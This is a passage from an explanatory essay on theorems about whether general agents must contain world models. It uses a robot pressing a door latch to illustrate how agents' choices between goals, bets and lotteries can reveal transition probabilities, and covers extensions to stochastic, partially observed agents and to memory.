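To get the estimate, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. Suppose pressing a latch opens it with probability 0.7, and the door shuts again before each new press. The agent must achieve one of these:

- Raise the arm first, then press the latch ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Lower the arm first, then press the latch ten times and have it open more than k times.

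The first movement only shows which goal the agent has chosen. After that the agent cannot influence the count, because every press has the same chance of opening the latch. A good agent therefore has to choose the likelier goal at the start. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lower |
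| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Lower |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Raise |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Raise |

The experimenter asks about every k from 0 to 10. An optimal agent switches from lowering to raising its arm at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. The experimenter needs to see only the agent's first move after each question, not the latch.

The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the agent would switch at the same place for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Ten presses correspond to a depth of 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, and with δ = 0 the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the goals would need 2,100 presses.

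A less competent agent may switch at a different number. With δ = 0.5, choosing "at most 6" is acceptable because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and choosing "more than 7" is also acceptable. The agent can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. The guaranteed upper bound on the error rises to 0.205.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

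### Goals that do not require the model

An agent that pursues only one-step goals does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, its choices give no useful bound on any transition probability. If pressing the latch works 70 per cent of the time and kicking the door works 20 per cent, the agent only has to rank pressing above kicking, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 90 and 10.

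Looking further ahead does not prove that an agent has a model either, if the agent has only one goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is to open the door eventually. Pressing the latch until it opens is an optimal policy whether each press works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent, so the robot's success is almost no evidence of what it knows about the latch.

The theorem therefore does not apply to the door robots described earlier. DoorMan's policy does not accept goals such as opening a latch at most seven times in ten. VLAs do accept instructions, but LIBERO's instructions name objects and places, and the perturbation tests showed that a policy can often follow them by repeating movements from training. A regret bound over deep, varied goals is a much stronger requirement than a high score on a fixed set of tasks.

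### Whether the model is inside the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and that its activations must encode one too because they produce its choices. This is true only in a weak sense of "encode". The estimate of 0.7 comes from comparing the agent's choices across 11 goals. For each goal, the agent only has to determine whether "at most k" is more likely than "more than k", so the proof does not require an activation that represents 0.7.

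A small table could give the same answers: "lower" for k from 0 to 6, and "raise" for k from 7 to 10. A robot could fill in the table by trial and error, testing both first moves for each k and keeping the more successful one. From the finished table, one could work out that the latch's probability is between 0.65 and 0.74, although no entry would contain a probability. So the theorem does not show that the model is explicit in any of the senses distinguished in the first section. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

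It becomes implausible that an agent relies on a table as its range of goals grows. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions, and a table covering ten-press tests of them all would need 22,000 entries for a single starting state. The theorem's full set of goals is vastly larger. A network of limited size would do better to store the probabilities and work out the comparisons when it needs them. A truly general agent therefore probably has an internal model, but this argument is separate from the proof. It relies on efficient storage, much like OpenAI's argument about its robot hand.

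Richens and colleagues see their procedure as having an advantage over probes because it needs no training on the true states of the world. But like a probe, it does some of the computation itself, because it combines answers that the agent may never combine.

They also warn that interventions on activations risk circular reasoning. In their view, expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its model already assumes that it has a causal model. That would be a fair objection to an experimenter who took the response for granted. In the Sokoban experiments, though, the researchers measured the response, and some edits failed, so a successful edit was evidence about how the agent worked.

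The behavioural method can also miss a model. An agent may know exactly how a latch behaves but plan so badly that it fails to meet the regret bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might still find the model in such a case.

### Agents that choose at random

The original theorem assumes that the agent's choices are deterministic and that it observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but requires δ to be below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move, then carried out the chosen goal perfectly, would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the latch. The guarantee is also weaker. For the latch, with ten presses and δ = 0.2, the maximum error rises from 0.16 to 0.37.

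Cifuentes also finds simpler questions that serve the same purpose. The experimenter can ask the agent to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. For the latch, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.343, four in a row 0.240, and a single failure 0.3. An optimal agent therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. Those two choices are enough to show that the latch's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, for an optimal deterministic agent, the error of this method shrinks faster with depth than the original bound does.

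Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of extending the theorem to hidden states. Because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit, an agent that cannot tell any state from another can choose the better first move, act at random from then on, and still achieve the goal with the highest possible probability. It may not even notice that it has achieved the goal. The theorem therefore tests an agent's knowledge of probabilities, not its skill at moving. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly, as a robot does at a spring-loaded door.

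### Bets, thresholds and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case regret bound with an average over the test goals. This suits real agents better, and it helps explain why the procedure worked on Richens and colleagues' imperfect ones. Nayebi treats each choice as a bet. If the better option succeeds with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, the regret is

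δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability that the agent picks the worse option. A mistake on a near coin-flip costs little, so only clear-cut bets say much about what the agent must know. If its average regret is low, it must usually get those bets right.

When the agent cannot observe the full state, its bets may not reveal the probabilities, even if they are optimal. An optimal agent would bet that the latch will open whether it works 70 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. Nayebi solves this by offering a choice between the latch and a lottery with a known chance of winning, λ. If the latch works 70 per cent of the time and there are ten lotteries, at λ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers the latch up to 0.65 and the lottery from 0.75. It chooses the latch seven times out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

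An experimenter could give a robot a similar choice by letting it press once on either of two doors. The experimenter would vary how often the second door opens and look for the point where the robot switches doors. If the experimenter then loosened the first door's latch and let the robot try it a few times, the switching point should move. That would show that the robot's choices track how reliable this latch is, but not that the robot can predict anything else about the door.

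Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose a robot twice faces a closed door with its handle turned, and its current sensor readings are identical both times. The first time, it has just pushed without result, and pulling will open the door with probability 0.9. The second time, it has just pulled without result, and the probability is 0.1. If its memory is the same both times, it must bet the same way. If it bets "open" with probability q, its regret is 0.89 × (1 − q) the first time and 0.89 × q the second, which averages about 0.44 whatever q is. A robot with lower average regret on such pairs must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

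The ETH Zurich policies that shifted between postures do not contradict this, because their sensor readings included the posture and so differed between the two cases. The theorem also requires the memory to distinguish only the histories that the bets test. If no bet depends on the door's weight, a robot can do well without remembering it. In these proofs, unlike in ordinary door opening, the agent's task is to bet on what will happen, so it is not very surprising that a successful agent must carry information about it.
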